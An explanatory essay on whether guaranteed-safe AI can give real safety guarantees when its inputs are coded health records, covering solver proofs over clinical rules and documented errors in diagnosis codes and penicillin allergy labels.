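# Coded health records as inputs to guaranteed-safe AI

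## What a safety guarantee needs and how a medical code is made

Guaranteed-safe AI is an approach to AI safety in which developers give a system a quantitative guarantee, ideally a mathematical proof that it will stay within stated limits. A coded health record is the list of standard codes that hospitals, clinics and insurers hold for a patient's diagnoses, procedures, drugs and allergies. Software already uses these lists for tasks such as warning of drug conflicts and calculating payments. Coded records are relevant to guaranteed-safe AI because proofs about software are easiest when the inputs are already symbols, as diagnosis codes appear to be. But people assign the codes, lately with help from AI tools, under payment rules, time pressure and conventions that change from year to year. Whether a healthcare decision based on codes can have a real guarantee depends on how the codes are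 assigned at least as much as on the proof.

### The guarantee and its three components

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defined guaranteed-safe AI, starting from the limits of testing. Testers can find failures but cannot show that none remain. ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, yet users bypassed its safeguards within a day of its release. Test results also hold only while the conditions of use resemble those of the test.

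They therefore ask for three components. A world model is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. A verifier shows how far the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The result may be a proof that covers every input, an upper limit on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of such a limit that converges as computation grows.

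Under the definition, the specification should also encode society's criteria for risk, ideally after collective deliberation. The world model should cover every future effect that matters to the specification, using a conservative over-approximation where feasible. A sound over-approximation allows at least everything that can really happen. For example, a traffic model might allow any pedestrian to step into the road at any moment. Real pedestrians do only some of what the model allows, so a car that never hits one in the model will not hit one on the street.

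One of the paper's plainer examples is the synthesis of DNA to order. The input is a sequence of letters. The specification requires the system to reject sequences that someone could use to produce pathogens or toxins, and the world model relates molecular structure to disease. The system must establish, for each sequence, that the risk of harmful use stays below a conservative bound. Without the world model, one could still prove that the system rejects every sequence on a given list, but that proof would cover only inputs and outputs. People care about whether anyone falls ill, so Dalrymple and colleagues use the world model to relate inputs to that outcome.

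Every such guarantee depends on the accuracy of its world model, and the paper includes a simple calculation of how model errors weaken the guarantee. Suppose a proof covers n steps, and the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. Then the system satisfies the specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 1 percent and n is 100, that lower limit is about 37 percent, even if the proof is flawless. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can build good enough world models outside narrow engineering.

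### The perception gap

Formal verification, the branch of computer science that supplies the proofs, had its early successes with systems that interact with their environment through a well-defined interface. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) cites as examples device drivers and the protocols that keep copies of data consistent inside a computer. A verifier needs a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property to check, and engineers could write down all three in those cases.

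To prove that a self-driving car's object recogniser is correct, someone must first state formally what a correct answer is for every possible image. *VERIFAI* (2019), which presents a toolkit for analysing such systems, calls this "extremely difficult, if not impossible". *CAMUS* (2019), on the specification of perception systems, explains that no exact characterisation exists of what a pedestrian is or looks like, let alone one that allows for weather, light and camera angle. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) points out that a logical definition of a pedestrian has to mention other concepts that are also hard to define, and that the input is an array of pixels, which are not symbols. The perception gap is this lack of a formal statement of when a system has correctly recognised the state of the world from raw signals. The gap applies to human perception too.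 *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) remarks that a physicist can typically program a rocket-steering algorithm but not the image processing they use to recognise their own mother.

One way to avoid the gap is to specify the behaviour of the whole vehicle instead of the recogniser. As Seshia and colleagues point out, "Keep a minimum distance from every object" is easy to formalise and mentions no neural network. But the car still has to locate the objects, so the proof needs some assumption about how well it perceives them. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes methods that estimate a bound on perception error from data and use it in a symbolic analysis of where the vehicle can end up. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) reviews work that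 models the camera and the network together with a confusion matrix, a table of how often the recogniser reports each label for each true object.

None of this had closed the gap by 2026. *Making Embodied AI Reliable* (2026) finds that existing techniques struggle to connect neural perception with symbolic reasoning in open-ended surroundings. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) adds that sensor noise and uncertainty inevitably carry over into the symbolic description the perception system builds, so the description can be as wrong as the perception that produced it.

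Symbolic inputs seem to avoid all this. *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) contrasts self-driving cars, which have to construct a picture of the road, with traditional systems that read their state directly from sensors. A program that takes in diagnosis codes looks like a traditional system. In every record, ICD-10 codes for type 2 diabetes begin with E11. The vocabulary is finite and public, and a rule over codes only has to match strings. A verifier doesn't need to try every combination of codes, because only the codes the rule mentions can change the result.

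The DNA example shows where the resemblance may fail. The machine builds a molecule from the letters it is given, whereas a clinician has to examine a patient and then choose the symbol. That is an act of perception too, and nobody has formally stated when a clinician has performed it correctly.

### A diagnosis agent and a code reader

Dalrymple and colleagues include a medical example that falls into the perception gap. They sketch an agent that reads diagnostic notes and interprets medical images, then diagnoses disease and gives medical advice. Its specification is to diagnose precisely from the patient's symptoms, offer insight into the causes, and recommend precise and effective treatment. Its world model covers the human body, in sickness and in health, and the environmental factors that bring on a disease or change its course. Each line of this short sketch contains an unsolved problem.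 For example, there is no formal criterion for having read a scan correctly, and no model of the body from which one could prove, in general, that a treatment will work.

A much narrower system would read only codes. For example, a program could approve or block prescriptions for anticoagulants, drugs that slow blood clotting and can kill a patient who is bleeding inside the skull. If the record carries a code for bleeding within the brain, the program blocks the drug. This specification fits on one line and the input is a finite list, so an ordinary solver could prove in moments, without a model of the body, that the program never approves the drug for a record with that code. However, the guarantee applies to the program's inputs and outputs rather than to patient outcomes. It doesn't cover a patient who is bleeding but whose record lacks the code.

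### What the codes are for

Several code systems meet in one patient's record, and they had different purposes from the start.

| System | What one code stands for | Original purpose |
|---|---|---|
| ICD-10 (World Health Organization) | A disease or cause of death | Statistics |
| ICD-10-CM (US version of ICD-10) | A diagnosis or reason for a visit | Statistics and reporting of illness; now also payment |
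| ICD-10-PCS (US) | A procedure during a hospital stay | Hospital reporting and billing |
| CPT (American Medical Association) | A service or procedure by a doctor | Reporting and billing |
| SNOMED CT (international) | A clinical finding, disorder, procedure or substance | Clinicians' own records of care |
| RxNorm (US), dm+d (UK) | A drug, usually with strength and form | Prescribing, and exchange between computer systems |
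| ATC (World Health Organization) | A drug's place in a scheme of body systems and uses | Statistics on drug use |

SNOMED CT and the prescribing codes come closest to what automated treatment decisions would need, because clinicians and pharmacists use them in the course of care. The diagnosis codes that researchers and payers rely on most come instead from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), which grew out of a list of 179 causes of death that the French physician Jacques Bertillon introduced in 1893. A payer and a statistics office write the current American rules, the *ICD-10-CM Official Guidelines for Coding and Reporting* (2026), with the approval of a hospital association and a coders' association. The payer is CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for people over 65. The statistics office is the National Center for Health Statistics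 (NCHS).

A statistical classification needs a category for every case, so some categories describe the paperwork rather than the patient. Under the guidelines, a coder uses an "unspecified" code when the notes lack the detail for a more exact one, and an "other" code when the notes contain the detail but the classification has no code for it. The codes also change every year. Unbound Medicine's *About ICD-10-CM Coding Guide* puts the number of diagnosis codes at 74,879 from October 2026, after 190 additions and 30 deletions. There are 79,256 hospital procedure codes, according to *FY 2027 ICD-10-PCS code set and guidelines released*, a notice from ACDIS, a trade body for documentation specialists. A verifier can handle a vocabulary of that size and a yearly update, but the code list does not show how people choose among the codes.

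### One hospital stay, from patient to payment

In *Measuring Diagnoses*, O'Malley, Cook and colleagues (2005) traced how an American hospital produces a diagnosis code. Their figures predate ICD-10-CM and AI-written notes, but the order of events has changed little. Suppose a patient arrives with a headache and a weak arm.

The patient first decides what to mention. Someone frightened or confused may report a headache but leave out dizziness, or may not have noticed a small loss of vision. An admission clerk clears the insurance using a provisional diagnosis. The clinician then chooses questions and tests, limited by time, equipment and current medical knowledge, and makes a diagnosis. For some conditions, no test is conclusive. At the time of the study, a transient ischaemic attack, a brief interruption of blood flow to part of the brain, was defined as having symptoms that disappeared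 within 24 hours, and no blood test or scan could confirm it. Doctors who judged the same cases agreed 57 percent of the time. Their kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, was just over 0.40.

Next the clinician writes down the diagnosis, usually in a hurry and with five to ten synonyms to choose from. O'Malley and colleagues describe a stroke that one doctor records as an intracerebral haemorrhage and another as a cerebrovascular accident. Both terms are technically correct. In ICD-9, the edition then in use, the haemorrhage was code 431 and the vaguer term was code 436. An anticoagulant program that blocked the drug only on code 431 would block it for this patient if the doctor wrote "intracerebral haemorrhage" but approve it if the doctor wrote "cerebrovascular accident". The program's proof would hold in both cases.

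The notes then go to a clinical coder, a person trained to turn them into standard codes, who as a rule never meets the patient. The coder may have to work through a thick file, or an incomplete one if the hospital has coding done before discharge to speed up the bill. The coder also decides which condition is the principal diagnosis, the one chiefly responsible for the admission, and the order can affect payment. The rules limit the coder's discretion in ways that an outsider might not expect:

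- A statement by the responsible clinician that the patient has a condition is enough. CMS and NCHS specify that coders do not apply the clinical criteria behind the diagnosis. If the notes conflict, the coder asks the clinician.
- Where the classification joins two conditions by the word "with" or "in", coders presume that they are related, even if no clinician has written so, unless the notes clearly state otherwise or another rule demands an explicit link.
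- Coders in outpatient clinics must not code a diagnosis that the clinician calls "probable" or "suspected"; they code the symptoms. Hospitals follow a different practice, and the guidelines include instructions for flagging a "probable" final diagnosis after an admission. The words "probable pneumonia" can thus lead to a pneumonia code in a hospital and to a code for a cough in a clinic.

Payment also influences coders' choices. Upcoding means assigning codes that pay more than the patient's condition or care supports, and O'Malley and colleagues list it as a source of error alongside unintentional mistakes caused by inattention or inadequate training. In the process they describe, a physician attests at the end that the codes are accurate, often with a heavy workload and a fading memory of the case.

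A program called a grouper then sorts the codes into a diagnosis-related group, which Medicare has used since October 1983 to set what it pays for an acute hospital stay. The grouper's inputs and outputs are symbols, so a verifier could prove a great deal about it, but all the judgements about the patient are made before it runs.

### The patient, the record and the link between them

Let x be the patient's actual condition, whether or not anyone has recorded it, and let r be the coded record. We can then describe the whole path from bedside to code as P(r given x), the probability that a patient in condition x ends up with record r.

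This fits the formal definition in Dalrymple and colleagues, which separates the states of the world from the observations a system receives. The system chooses its actions based on its observations and past actions, not on the state itself. In their terms, x is a state and r is an observation, and the world model has to connect the two. P(r given x) also corresponds to the confusion matrix of the perception researchers, with clinicians and coders in place of the camera and the network.

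Write a(r) for the action a program takes on record r. The proof about the anticoagulant program has the form "for every r, a(r) obeys the rule". It covers all possible records, and x does not occur in it. To find out how often the program endangers someone, one has to add up over patients and records:

risk = sum over all x and r of P(x) × P(r given x) × h(x, r)

Here P(x) is how common condition x is, and h(x, r) equals 1 if the action a(r) endangers a patient in condition x and 0 otherwise. Suppose 10 percent of patients have the dangerous condition and the code is missing for 20 percent of those. If every patient is a candidate for the drug, the program wrongly approves it for 2 percent of all patients, even though the proof is still correct.

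A world model can represent human behaviour as a set of possibilities without a probability for each, as Dalrymple and colleagues suggest. Doing the same for coding, by allowing any patient to have any record, would be sound but useless. Any bleeding patient might then lack the code, so the only program that could be proved safe is one that never approves the drug. Seshia and colleagues warn of a similar effect in traffic, where an over-approximation of the environment produces so many spurious failures that verification loses its practical value. A useful guarantee therefore needs some limit on how far records can differ from patients' actual conditions. Somebody has to defend that limit with evidence, and renew the evidence when payers, coding rules or note-taking habits change.

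### Measuring the link

Studies of code accuracy supply part of that evidence. Their basic measures come from a table like this one, which uses invented figures for 1,000 patients.

| | Has the condition | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code present | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Code absent | 20 | 860 | 880 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with a condition who carry its code, here 80 of 100, or 80 percent. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of patients carrying a code who have the condition, here 80 of 120, or 67 percent. If a program blocks a drug whenever it finds the code, the 20 patients who have the condition but not the code may receive a drug that is dangerous for them, and the 40 who have the code but not the condition go without a drug they could have taken safely.

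Sensitivity is one of the probabilities in P(r given x). PPV is the probability that a patient whose record has the code has the condition, so it also depends on how common the condition is. Suppose only 10 of the 1,000 patients had the condition, and clinicians and coders made errors at the same rates as before. Then 8 patients would carry the code correctly and about 44 wrongly, and the PPV would drop to 15 percent. A PPV measured in a specialist ward is therefore a poor guide to the PPV of the same code in a general population.

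To fill in such a table, researchers have to know who really has the condition. They usually use chart review, in which they reread the full notes and judge whether the code was right. Results vary widely by condition, hospital and period. O'Malley and colleagues hold that physicians' reading of a chart is a true standard for judging coders' choices from the same chart, but that no gold standard exists for the diagnosis itself. Chart review compares r with x only through the notes, so it will often count a mistaken diagnosis as accurate if the doctor wrote it down clearly and the coder translated it faithfully.

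In *Assessing the accuracy of administrative data in health information systems*, a team led by John Peabody got closer to x by sending trained actors with simulated illnesses on unannounced visits to three sites between March and July 2002. The team knew the correct diagnosis for each of the 348 visits in advance, so it could tell a doctor's misdiagnosis apart from a missing or wrongly completed form. The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF 2004) reported that the records were wrong about the diagnosis 43 percent of the time. The doctors were seeing strangers on a single visit, so the figure is probably too high for patients whom a clinic has known for years. But when a doctor recorded a misdiagnosis, a reviewer with only the chart would have had little chance of noticing.

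## Machine-checked treatment guidelines: what can be proved if the record is true

This section assumes that none of these errors occur and every code in a record matches the patient. Medicine then seems well suited to formal proof, because doctors follow written guidelines for many diseases, and much of a guideline consists of conditions and actions, such as starting a treatment when a patient is a certain age and has a blood level above a threshold. Computer scientists have been translating guidelines into logic and checking them by machine for more than two decades.

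### From guideline text to theorem prover

Protocure, a European research project, was an early and thorough attempt. Its team picked two guidelines, as ten Teije, Marcos and colleagues explained in *Improving medical protocols by formal methods* (2006). One, from the American Academy of Pediatrics, covered jaundice in healthy full-term newborns, and the other, from the Dutch association of general practitioners, covered type 2 diabetes. Both had appeared in peer-reviewed journals, so nobody could blame any faults a machine found on unusually careless writing.

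Jaundice in newborns comes from a high level of bilirubin, a yellow pigment, in the blood. It often clears up without treatment, but very high levels can harm the nervous system, so doctors sometimes lower them with phototherapy, placing the baby under special lamps. The guideline was ten pages of text, tables and a flowchart. The team first rewrote it in Asbru, a language that represents a medical protocol as a hierarchy of plans. A plan has intentions (states or actions to achieve, maintain or avoid), conditions for starting, aborting and completing it, time limits, and a body of steps. For example, one intention of the plan for intensive phototherapy is a normal bilirubin level, and the plan is aborted if the treatment fails to lower the level within four hours. The Asbru version of the whole guideline has about 40 plans and is 18 pages long.

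The team then translated the plans into the logic of KIV, a theorem-proving program that checks every step of a proof while a person guides it. To do this, they had to give the main parts of Asbru an exact mathematical meaning, because nobody can prove anything about an ambiguous notation.

Translating a guideline into a formal language can expose gaps before any proof begins. In the Asbru model, a plan that runs alongside the treatment requires a new bilirubin value every 12 to 24 hours, but intensive phototherapy has to stop if the level has not fallen after 4 hours. A paediatrician would think to order an earlier blood test, but unless another step in the model orders one, the program will not have the value it needs to determine whether to stop.

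Once the text is formal, a team can test properties specific to the disease, such as whether the jaundice plans achieve their stated intentions, and requirements that any good guideline should meet. *Checking the quality of clinical guidelines* (2008) gives the example that a guideline should not lead to redundant prescriptions. In the jaundice and diabetes work, ten Teije and colleagues chose properties that looked feasible to prove, so their results may provide little evidence about the harder questions.

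The team looked for ambiguities, gaps and contradictions in texts that had already passed expert review. A panel of medical experts graded the errors the team found from trivial to serious, and concluded that the problems were serious ones that guidelines should avoid. This met ten Teije and colleagues' modest criterion for success, which was to find either one serious error or several trivial ones.

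Protocure's *Project objectives* cited this one-year pilot as evidence that verification was possible in practice as well as in principle. A second phase moved on to the Dutch breast cancer guideline, whose first chapter alone needed about 30 plans. *Using model checking for critiquing based on clinical guidelines* (Groot, Hommersom and colleagues, 2009) applied the method to the care that patients receive. It compared breast cancer treatment with the guideline using model checking, an automatic search through the states a system can reach.

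In Asbru, a clinician's action is a "user-performed" step that the model does not break down further, and bilirubin values are inputs that someone enters. The proofs assume that a nurse drew blood from the right baby and typed the right number.

### One rule over codes

Modelling the jaundice guideline took considerable effort. For small sets of rules, a constraint solver can now produce the proofs automatically. It searches for values that satisfy a list of conditions, or proves that none exist.

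Conflicts between treatments are a natural use for solvers, because guidelines tend to deal with one disease at a time and many patients have several. Suppose a clinic combines its rules on gout, knee arthritis and blood thinning in a program that recommends or withholds naproxen, an anti-inflammatory painkiller. Naproxen raises the risk of serious bleeding in a patient who takes warfarin, an anticoagulant. The program reads three facts from the coded record:

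- G: the record has a code for gout (M10 in ICD-10).
- K: the record has a code for osteoarthritis of the knee (M17).
- W: the drug list contains warfarin.

It then goes down a list of rules and applies the first one that matches:

1. If G, recommend naproxen.
2. If W, withhold naproxen.
3. If K, recommend naproxen.
4. Otherwise, withhold naproxen.

The safety specification is that the program never recommends naproxen when W is true. Writing N for "the program recommends naproxen", the four rules amount to

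N = G or (K and not W)

The solver looks for a record that breaks the specification, which means a record with both W and N true:

W and (G or (K and not W))

The part with K drops out because W cannot be both true and false. That leaves "W and G", which the solver can satisfy. It returns the counterexample G true, W true, K false, which describes a patient with gout who takes warfarin. The rules do include a safeguard for warfarin, but the gout rule comes before it.

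Moving the warfarin rule to the top fixes the program. It then recommends naproxen only if "(not W) and (G or K)" is true, so a violation would need W to be both true and false. The solver finds that no record satisfies the conditions for a violation. This is a proof that covers all eight combinations of G, K and W, and so every possible record. A person could check eight combinations by hand, but 40 such facts would give more than a trillion, and the solver would still work on the formula instead of trying them one at a time.

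*Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer?* (2026) includes a case much like this one, in which a high-priority rule bypasses a safety guard and recommends a forbidden drug to a patient on an anticoagulant. The study compared Z3, a widely used solver, with other ways of finding such faults in 832 synthetic sets of clinical rules, 612 of which violated their safety property. Some sets covered a single visit and others a series of visits. In one multi-visit set, the program closed a patient's request for social help after several visits although nobody had dealt with it.

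| Method | Violations found (of 612) | False alarms (of 220) | Average time per rule set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z3 solver | 612 | 0 | 0.003 seconds |
| GPT-5.5, a leading language model at the time | 612 | 0 | 5.9 seconds |
| Qwen3-8B, a small open model | 602 | 11 | 30.2 seconds |
| 1,000 random test inputs | 569 | 0 | 0.004 seconds |

Random testing did worst on faults that appear only when many conditions coincide, and so did physicians. Three physicians who judged a subset of 30 rule sets found 16 of the 20 violations by majority vote, but only one of the four that depended on six conditions. The researchers had expected the solver to find more violations than the language models, but GPT-5.5 found at least as many. Their case for the solver rests on its lower cost and on the kind of evidence it returns. A solver's proof covers every input, whereas a model's verdict is credible because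 the model has usually been right. The solver's software can also have faults. The researchers' own verifier counted a timeout as a proof of safety until they noticed the error and fixed it.

The researchers also encoded three published guidelines. For one on feverish infants, the solver proved over all 1,696 combinations of age and test results that the program never sends home a baby whom the guideline would keep in hospital. When the researchers left out one criterion, a high count of certain white blood cells, the solver found a case the program would get wrong, a 22-day-old with a high count whom it would send home. For a stroke guideline, the solver proved that the program never recommends alteplase, a drug that dissolves clots, to a patient with bleeding inside the skull. The researchers planted the errors themselves, so the exercise shows that a solver can catch such errors but not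 how often programmers make them.

*Which Decisions Live in the Provable Layer?* states that its guarantee depends on the specification being right and does not cover how faithfully the rules represent a working clinical system.

### Language models with and without a solver

A language model could do the laborious part of Protocure's work, turning prose into rules, and a solver could do the proofs. Recent systems do some of this, though they vary in how much logic they use for the checking. *Haibu Mathematical-Medical Intelligent Agent* (Zhang and Kong, 2025) describes a system in which a language model extracts if-then rules from manuals and guidelines, experts confirm them, and the system uses them to audit payment codes and health records. Zhang and Kong compare the audit to theorem proving, but the auditor is another language model, which they admit can be wrong. They suggest running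 it several times and treating disagreement as a warning. Across their tests it caught more than 98 percent of errors on average, with false alarms below 1 percent, but a language model had written the test cases and the researchers had planted the errors. These detection rates are good, but they don't guarantee that the system will audit the next record correctly.

*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains*, by Sigloch and Benzmüller (2026), describes a system that helps write damage reports on medical devices. Before the language model writes anything, a logical procedure checks that the structured input fields are complete and consistent. This check is decidable, meaning that it always ends with a correct yes or no, but the logical guarantee covers only those fields. After the model has written the report, the system compares dates and serial numbers exactly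 with the source, but it can only score free text for similarity. It detected over 83 percent of invented details in structured items and 72 percent of invented statements in prose.

### Impossible records and false ones

A proof is only as good as the record it relies on. Software can check the record first, but such checks work by rejecting combinations that should not occur, and most false records describe something that could well have occurred. Payers already use these checks. Medicare, for example, runs hospital claims through a code editor, a program that flags invalid codes and diagnoses that do not fit the patient's age. A solver could easily verify such a program, but if a coder entered pneumonia for a 70-year-old who had bronchitis, the entry would break no rule about age or sex.

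Checks can also reject true records. Zhang and Kong say their system should flag a mismatch if a patient with pneumonia had a coronary bypass operation. But patients do catch pneumonia while recovering from heart surgery, so such a record can be true even though pneumonia would be an odd reason for a bypass.

A well-known case from England shows how easily people make the same mistake. In *The importance of knowing context of hospital episode statistics*, a letter to the *BMJ*, Brennan, Watson and colleagues (2012) reported that English hospitals had recorded over 17,000 male inpatient admissions to obstetrics in 2009–10, over 8,000 to gynaecology, and nearly 20,000 midwife episodes for male patients. They joked about innovative services and suggested that the numbers might at least partly reflect data errors, some of them due to similar specialty codes. Within three weeks, the head of the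 national statistics programme declared the riddle solved in a reply, *The riddle of the male obstetric patients* (Roebuck, 2012).

Brennan and colleagues had written "male", which includes babies, but later accounts said "men", as in FlowingData's *Why are so many men pregnant?* (2012). Readers of that blog passed on the explanation that 96 percent of the midwife cases were boys less than a week old. Blog comments are weak evidence for the exact figure, but newborn boys do spend time in maternity wards. One reader added that her husband had stayed on an obstetric floor after an operation on his tonsils and nose because the hospital had no other bed. A rule that rejected every male obstetric record would have thrown out many correct ones.

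Some men's health records do contain pregnancy codes. In *Pregnancy-Related Clinical Codes in Unlikely Populations in Primary Care*, Curtis, Inglesby and colleagues (2026) searched the records of 47 million adults registered with general practices in England, using the official list of codes for identifying pregnant patients during the Covid vaccination campaign. Between 0.1 and 0.4 of every 1,000 male patients had a recent code for pregnancy or delivery, as did up to 0.5 of every 1,000 women aged 70 or over.

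In practices that used software from the supplier TPP, the most common such code among men and older women was "knee presentation". It refers to a baby whose knee emerges first in labour, but its description does not mention a fetus. Curtis and colleagues think that some practices mistakenly added it to templates for patients with knee complaints. The code is valid, and SNOMED CT's hierarchy places it under "malpresentation of fetus". A program that correctly applied the hierarchy would therefore conclude that a man given this code for a sore knee was in labour.

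A check for men with pregnancy codes would catch him, but not a 30-year-old woman with the same sore knee and the same code. Among men aged 16 to 39 in TPP practices, about 0.1 in 1,000 had "knee presentation" as their latest pregnancy code. If the templates caused this error equally often for women of that age, a few hundred of the 3.66 million in those practices would have had a false pregnancy code, among more than 360,000 with recent codes for pregnancy or delivery. A researcher can use the records of men and older women to detect the error and estimate its size, but no rule over codes can pick out the young women whose records are wrong.

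Curtis and colleagues suggest looking for patients with a single obscure pregnancy code and no other sign of pregnancy, since a real birth usually leaves several codes. This would help, although it would also flag some women early in pregnancy. Another option is to compare two parts of the same record, as *Evaluating maternity care using national administrative health datasets* did for method of delivery in English hospital data. It found high agreement overall, with divergent coding in 11 of 136 hospital trusts. This comparison is useful for finding the trusts with a problem, but agreement is weaker evidence that an entry is true, because staff may have filled in both fields from the same mistaken note.

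### The objection from the real world, and the reply

Andrew Dickson made this objection in general form in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). Dickson argues that mathematical proofs apply to systems of symbols, and at best to "severely simplified, approximate and uncertain representations" of the world. One of Dickson's examples is the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. Engineers had verified that bugs in its software would not make the software fail, but they had proved nothing about the landing itself. Dickson adds that a guarantee about the world would also need detailed and complete data on the world's initial state, which nobody can collect for most serious AI risks.

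Nora Ammann, a co-author of the paper that defined guaranteed-safe AI, answered this and other criticisms in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Ammann concedes that the guarantees are about a model and that every model is imperfect. But a sound over-approximation can be true without being exact. A model that only predicts that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees does not have to predict the exact temperature, so it does not need complete initial data.

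Ammann also argues that a proved upper limit on the probability of a failure is a middle option between certainty and a mere estimate. After deployment, a runtime monitor can compare incoming data with the model's predictions and switch to a more cautious system when the two diverge. Ammann points out that any approach to AI safety rests on assumptions about the world that may be wrong, but this one at least requires developers to write them down.

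Dickson's argument about symbols is correct for coded records. The naproxen proof, like the proof about the Mars lander, rules out only a fault in the program. The demand for complete initial data is much less convincing, because deciding whether warfarin is a reason to withhold naproxen takes one correct fact, whether the patient is on warfarin, rather than a simulation of the human body. Dickson's objection doesn't address how reliable that fact has to be, or whether a hospital could ever show that it is reliable enough.

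Ammann's reply suggests that an answer would need an upper limit on the share of patients on warfarin whose drug lists omit it. The risk could then be calculated by the same multiplication as for the anticoagulant program, so the hard part is establishing the limit. Engineers can often derive a limit on temperature from physics, but a limit on missing entries has to come from an audit of particular clinics in a particular year, and recording habits change. English practices recorded the pregnancy code "knee presentation" 4,290 times in 2020–21 and 9,350 times in 2024–25, according to Curtis and colleagues. A limit on false pregnancy codes that was sound in the earlier year might well have failed in the later one. Ammann's reply does not explain how to obtain a sound limit on the behaviour of people filling in forms.

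Runtime monitoring has a related weakness. Ammann's example is a table-tennis robot, whose designers can compare the predicted flight of the ball with its actual flight. A monitor that reads medical records can check them only against other records. A patient whose warfarin is missing from the drug list looks just like a patient who does not take it, unless another entry reveals the omission, such as the repeated blood tests that doctors order for people on warfarin. These monitors seem well worth building, but they will miss errors that do not conflict with anything else in the patient's records.

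The switch to a more cautious system may be the most useful part of the reply, because in a clinic that system can be a person who asks the patient. Asking brings in new evidence about the patient's actual condition, which checks within the record cannot do. This matters most where software acts without a clinician, as an AI system that renews prescriptions in Utah now does. The switch also has to happen while recovery is still possible. One design that Ammann describes lets an advanced controller run freely as long as a simpler one could still bring the system back to safety. Stopping naproxen can return a patient to safety after a rash, but it may be too late after a bleed in the brain.

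Designers could also make the rule itself cautious, so that it chooses an action that is safe even if the entry is wrong. Whether such a rule would still be useful depends on how often entries are wrong, which researchers have measured for penicillin allergy.

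## Penicillin allergy labels: a provable rule acting on a mostly wrong entry

The rule "never prescribe penicillin to a patient with an allergy code" is one of the simplest safety rules a program could follow. As with the corrected naproxen rules, a solver can instantly prove that no record leads to a violation. The rule also seems cautious, since doctors can usually find another antibiotic.

Most people whose medical record carries a penicillin allergy label can take penicillin safely. *Penicillin allergy assessment pathway versus usual clinical care for primary care patients* (Sandoe, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) cites population studies in which 5 to 8 percent of people had the label. Fewer than 10 percent of labelled patients prove to be allergic when tested. In the United States, about 10 percent of patients have the label, according to *Mandatory linking of penicillin allergy “safety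 alert” with beta-lactam medication history* (Olans, Witt and colleagues, 2025).

### How patients get the label and why they keep it

A label often begins with a real event that someone misread. For example, a child with a virus takes amoxicillin, a common penicillin, and develops a rash. The virus caused it, but the parents and doctor blame the drug. Other patients get the label after nausea or a headache, which are side effects rather than allergies. Sandoe and colleagues note that some record systems make it hard to enter the two separately. *Pharmacist-led penicillin allergy interventions and delabeling outcomes* (2026) also lists family history as a cause, meaning that a patient may have the label because a relative reacted.

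Some of the wrong labels were once correct. *Risk of meticillin resistant Staphylococcus aureus and Clostridium difficile* (Blumenthal, Lu and colleagues, 2018) cites research that found four in five people with an immediate allergy to penicillin lose it within ten years.

Penicillin allergy labels accumulate easily. At Kaiser Permanente, a large health plan in California, 0.61 percent of courses of oral amoxicillin or ampicillin led to a new allergy report within 30 days, according to *Penicillin Allergy Testing and Delabeling for Patients Who Are Prescribed Penicillin*, a review for a World Health Organization guideline. Anaphylaxis, a sudden allergic reaction that can kill, followed one in 255,320 courses of oral penicillins. That is roughly 1,500 new allergy reports for every case of anaphylaxis, though some of the other reports will have reflected real but milder allergies.

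Once the label is in the record, a later doctor often has too little information to question it. Most record systems make the details of the reaction optional, so the entry may say only "penicillin allergy", whether the patient had a rash in infancy or collapsed last year. *Using the Electronic Health Record to Facilitate Drug Allergy Delabeling* (2025) reports that 30 to 50 percent of labels lack enough detail to judge the risk.

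Doctors also have little reason to risk removing a label. General practitioners interviewed for *Healthcare professionals' experiences of de-labelling erroneous penicillin allergy records in general practice* (2025) knew that wrong labels do harm, but they rarely challenged them because they feared for their patients and their own professional standing. A patient whose label is wrongly removed may react within an hour of taking penicillin, whereas the harm from a label left in place is hard to trace to anyone. A test would show whether the label is correct, but most eligible British patients are never offered one because clinics lack the capacity, according to *Patients' acceptance of a penicillin allergy de-labelling programme in primary care* (2025). In the trial by Sandoe and colleagues, two of the 446 patients who received usual care lost their label in a year.

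### What happens when doctors test the label

The decisive test is to give the patient penicillin under supervision. Sandoe and colleagues recruited 823 adults with a penicillin allergy label from 51 English general practices and offered testing to a randomly chosen half. Of the 365 who took the test, 30 (8 percent) were allergic. The trial excluded people with a history of anaphylaxis or serious skin reactions, so the share of all labelled patients who are allergic is probably somewhat higher. A year later, 321 of the 335 patients with a negative test had lost the label. In the group offered testing, 18 percent had received a penicillin for an infection where it is the first choice, compared with 3 percent in the group not offered testing.

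The label's PPV also depends on its wording. In *Delabelling beta-lactam allergy*, Molina-Molina, Garnica Velandia and colleagues (2024) drew a random sample from 10,935 recent labels in Catalan hospitals for beta-lactams, the family of antibiotics that includes the penicillins. Many patients declined or could not be reached by telephone, but 249 completed the study, and 75 percent of them were not allergic. Labels that read "penicillin" were wrong 91 percent of the time (a PPV of 9 percent), and labels that read "amoxicillin" were wrong 56 percent of the time (a PPV of 44 percent). Amoxicillin is a penicillin, so a program that applied the drug hierarchy correctly would treat the two labels alike despite their different PPVs.

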